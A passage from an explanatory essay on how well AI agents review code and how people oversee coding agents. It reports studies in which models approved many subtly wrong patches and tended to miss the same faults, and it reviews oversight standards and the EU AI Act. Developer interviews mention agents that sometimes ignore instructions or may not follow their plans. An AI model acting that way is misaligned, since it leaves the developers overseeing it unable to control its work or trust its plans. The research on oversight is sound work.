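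Agents' logs also make it possible to distinguish bugs the reviewer never looked at from bugs it looked at but missed, which is difficult with people. Across six leading models, the agent opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%, so agents rarely missed a bug because they hadn't opened the file. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for testing websites, because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request's description.

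The agents did worse on large changes, changes that mixed file types, and bugs that weren't visible in the diff. At one large company, only 23% of the known bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the agents' poorer performance on the company's code.

Shen and colleagues tested whether an agent would approve patches that look right but aren't. Three Claude 5.5 models, run at three levels of effort, reviewed 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the original SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could read the whole project and run its tests.

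The models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 0.7, so it could tell wrong patches from correct ones fairly well but leaned towards approval.

These were unusually hard cases, because patches with more obvious faults would have failed the original tests. The stricter standard may also have counted some acceptable patches as wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI model judged that the original problem report didn't call for the behaviour the failing test checked. Without those patches, Opus at high effort accepted eight of 23 (35%), which is still a lot for a reviewer with the final say. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI review to decide whether code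 may proceed, but the results are unfavourable to such products.

Of the 290 model reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the relevant defect in their comments. The models may have treated these defects as unimportant, and sometimes that may have been right. A person would have needed to read the comments to make that judgement, because "pass" alone didn't show that the review had found a defect.

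Monperrus expects agents to miss some faults and recommends that several independent ones agree before a change goes through. But agents tend to miss the same faults. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku, a smaller model, rejected 27 at high effort. Both models rejected 22 of the same patches, and at least one model rejected 34. With independent reviewers, those numbers would have been about 14 and 42. Models from different companies might overlap less, but when Yang and colleagues combined reviews by models from two companies, they found only one to four percentage points more bugs than with a single model, at more than three times the cost.

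### Where human attention could go

The two sides disagree less than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests. Yang and colleagues would also let agents handle narrow, low-stakes changes, and like Monperrus they want a person to decide on consequential ones. The harder question is who determines which changes are consequential. Monperrus would leave most new features to agents, and a button for downloading invoices sounds routine, but without an ownership check it exposes every customer's invoices. A team that sorts changes by risk therefore needs to know how often it misjudges them, and could find out by having people review a random sample of the changes it considers safe.

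Yang and colleagues suggest that human reviewers focus on large or mixed changes and on the long-term health of the code. In their data, people did better than agents on maintainability bugs and worse on severe bugs. The faults agents find hardest often depend on knowledge from outside the diff, such as what customers expect or how another system behaves. Reviewers with that knowledge may add more by checking the code against it than by rereading every line.

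One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues would go further. People would take full responsibility for making sure the tests capture what the product needs, and could then treat the code as "a complete black box". They would have to write complete requirements instead of reading code. If nobody at the online shop thinks to require that customers see only their own invoices, the tests won't check for it.

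No experiment has shown that redirecting reviewers in these ways stops more faults overall. The closest evidence is that reviewers found security flaws about three times as often when told to look for security issues. That supports giving reviewers a specific question, but it doesn't show what they would overlook elsewhere.

### Oversight before the review

People also oversee agents by preventing faulty changes from being written, which the four-step calculation doesn't measure. Suppose the shop's developers produce 100 faulty changes a month and stop 12.6% of them, so about 87 get through. If better planning halves the number of faulty changes and reviewers stop only 10% of the remaining 50, 45 get through, so customers are better off even though the review figures are worse.

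In interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing the result. Some developers divided a job into small pieces they could test separately, or wrote the crucial part of the code themselves and left the rest to the agent. One had learned not to leave the agent entirely unsupervised, because it forgot important technical decisions within hours and later made conflicting ones.

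Developers said agents sometimes ignored instructions, and that it was hard to know how much detail to provide. They rarely watched the agent work, possibly because it usually finished its small jobs quickly. Those who stepped in found it hard to redirect the agent, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Planning can also weaken the later review. Several developers treated a good plan as evidence of good code, although an agent may not follow its plan. Others relied on the agent most for work they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, which a log would record as a thorough review. He thought the lines "looked legit" but admitted that he wasn't able to judge Go code.

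The interviews show that developers do this work, but they don't measure how many faults it prevents. A company could investigate this by planting the same misunderstanding in the requirements for several tasks and recording whether people notice it in the plan, while the agent works, in the final review, or not at all.

### What standards and the law ask for

Audit standards mostly cover whether an organisation has a process. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates covering model development under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, ISO 42001 auditors check that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the systems they build. The approvals that Bashi AI collected for its SOC 2 audit had a similar limit.

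Some other industries do test people. Regulators license nuclear plant operators, for example, partly by examining what they know. Bodkin and colleagues note that the principles behind nuclear plants are well understood, which isn't yet true of advanced AI.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring effective oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and gives no method for testing whether overseers can do these things. Bodkin and colleagues write that the extent of the understanding it requires "is not well specified".

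These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Most coding tools won't be covered even then, because writing software isn't one of the listed uses. The law requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, though Dhanorkar and colleagues describe oversight as becoming "a strict legal mandate" for engineering organisations. If the online shop's developers used an agent to build software that ranks job applicants, Article 14 would apply to the ranking software and the people who oversee its use, but it wouldn't require anyone to review the agent's code line by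 line.

Tools for measuring review could themselves fall under the Act, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A company that used an AI system to score its developers from their review logs might therefore have to meet Article 14 for the scoring system, though not for the coding agent whose work the developers were reviewing.
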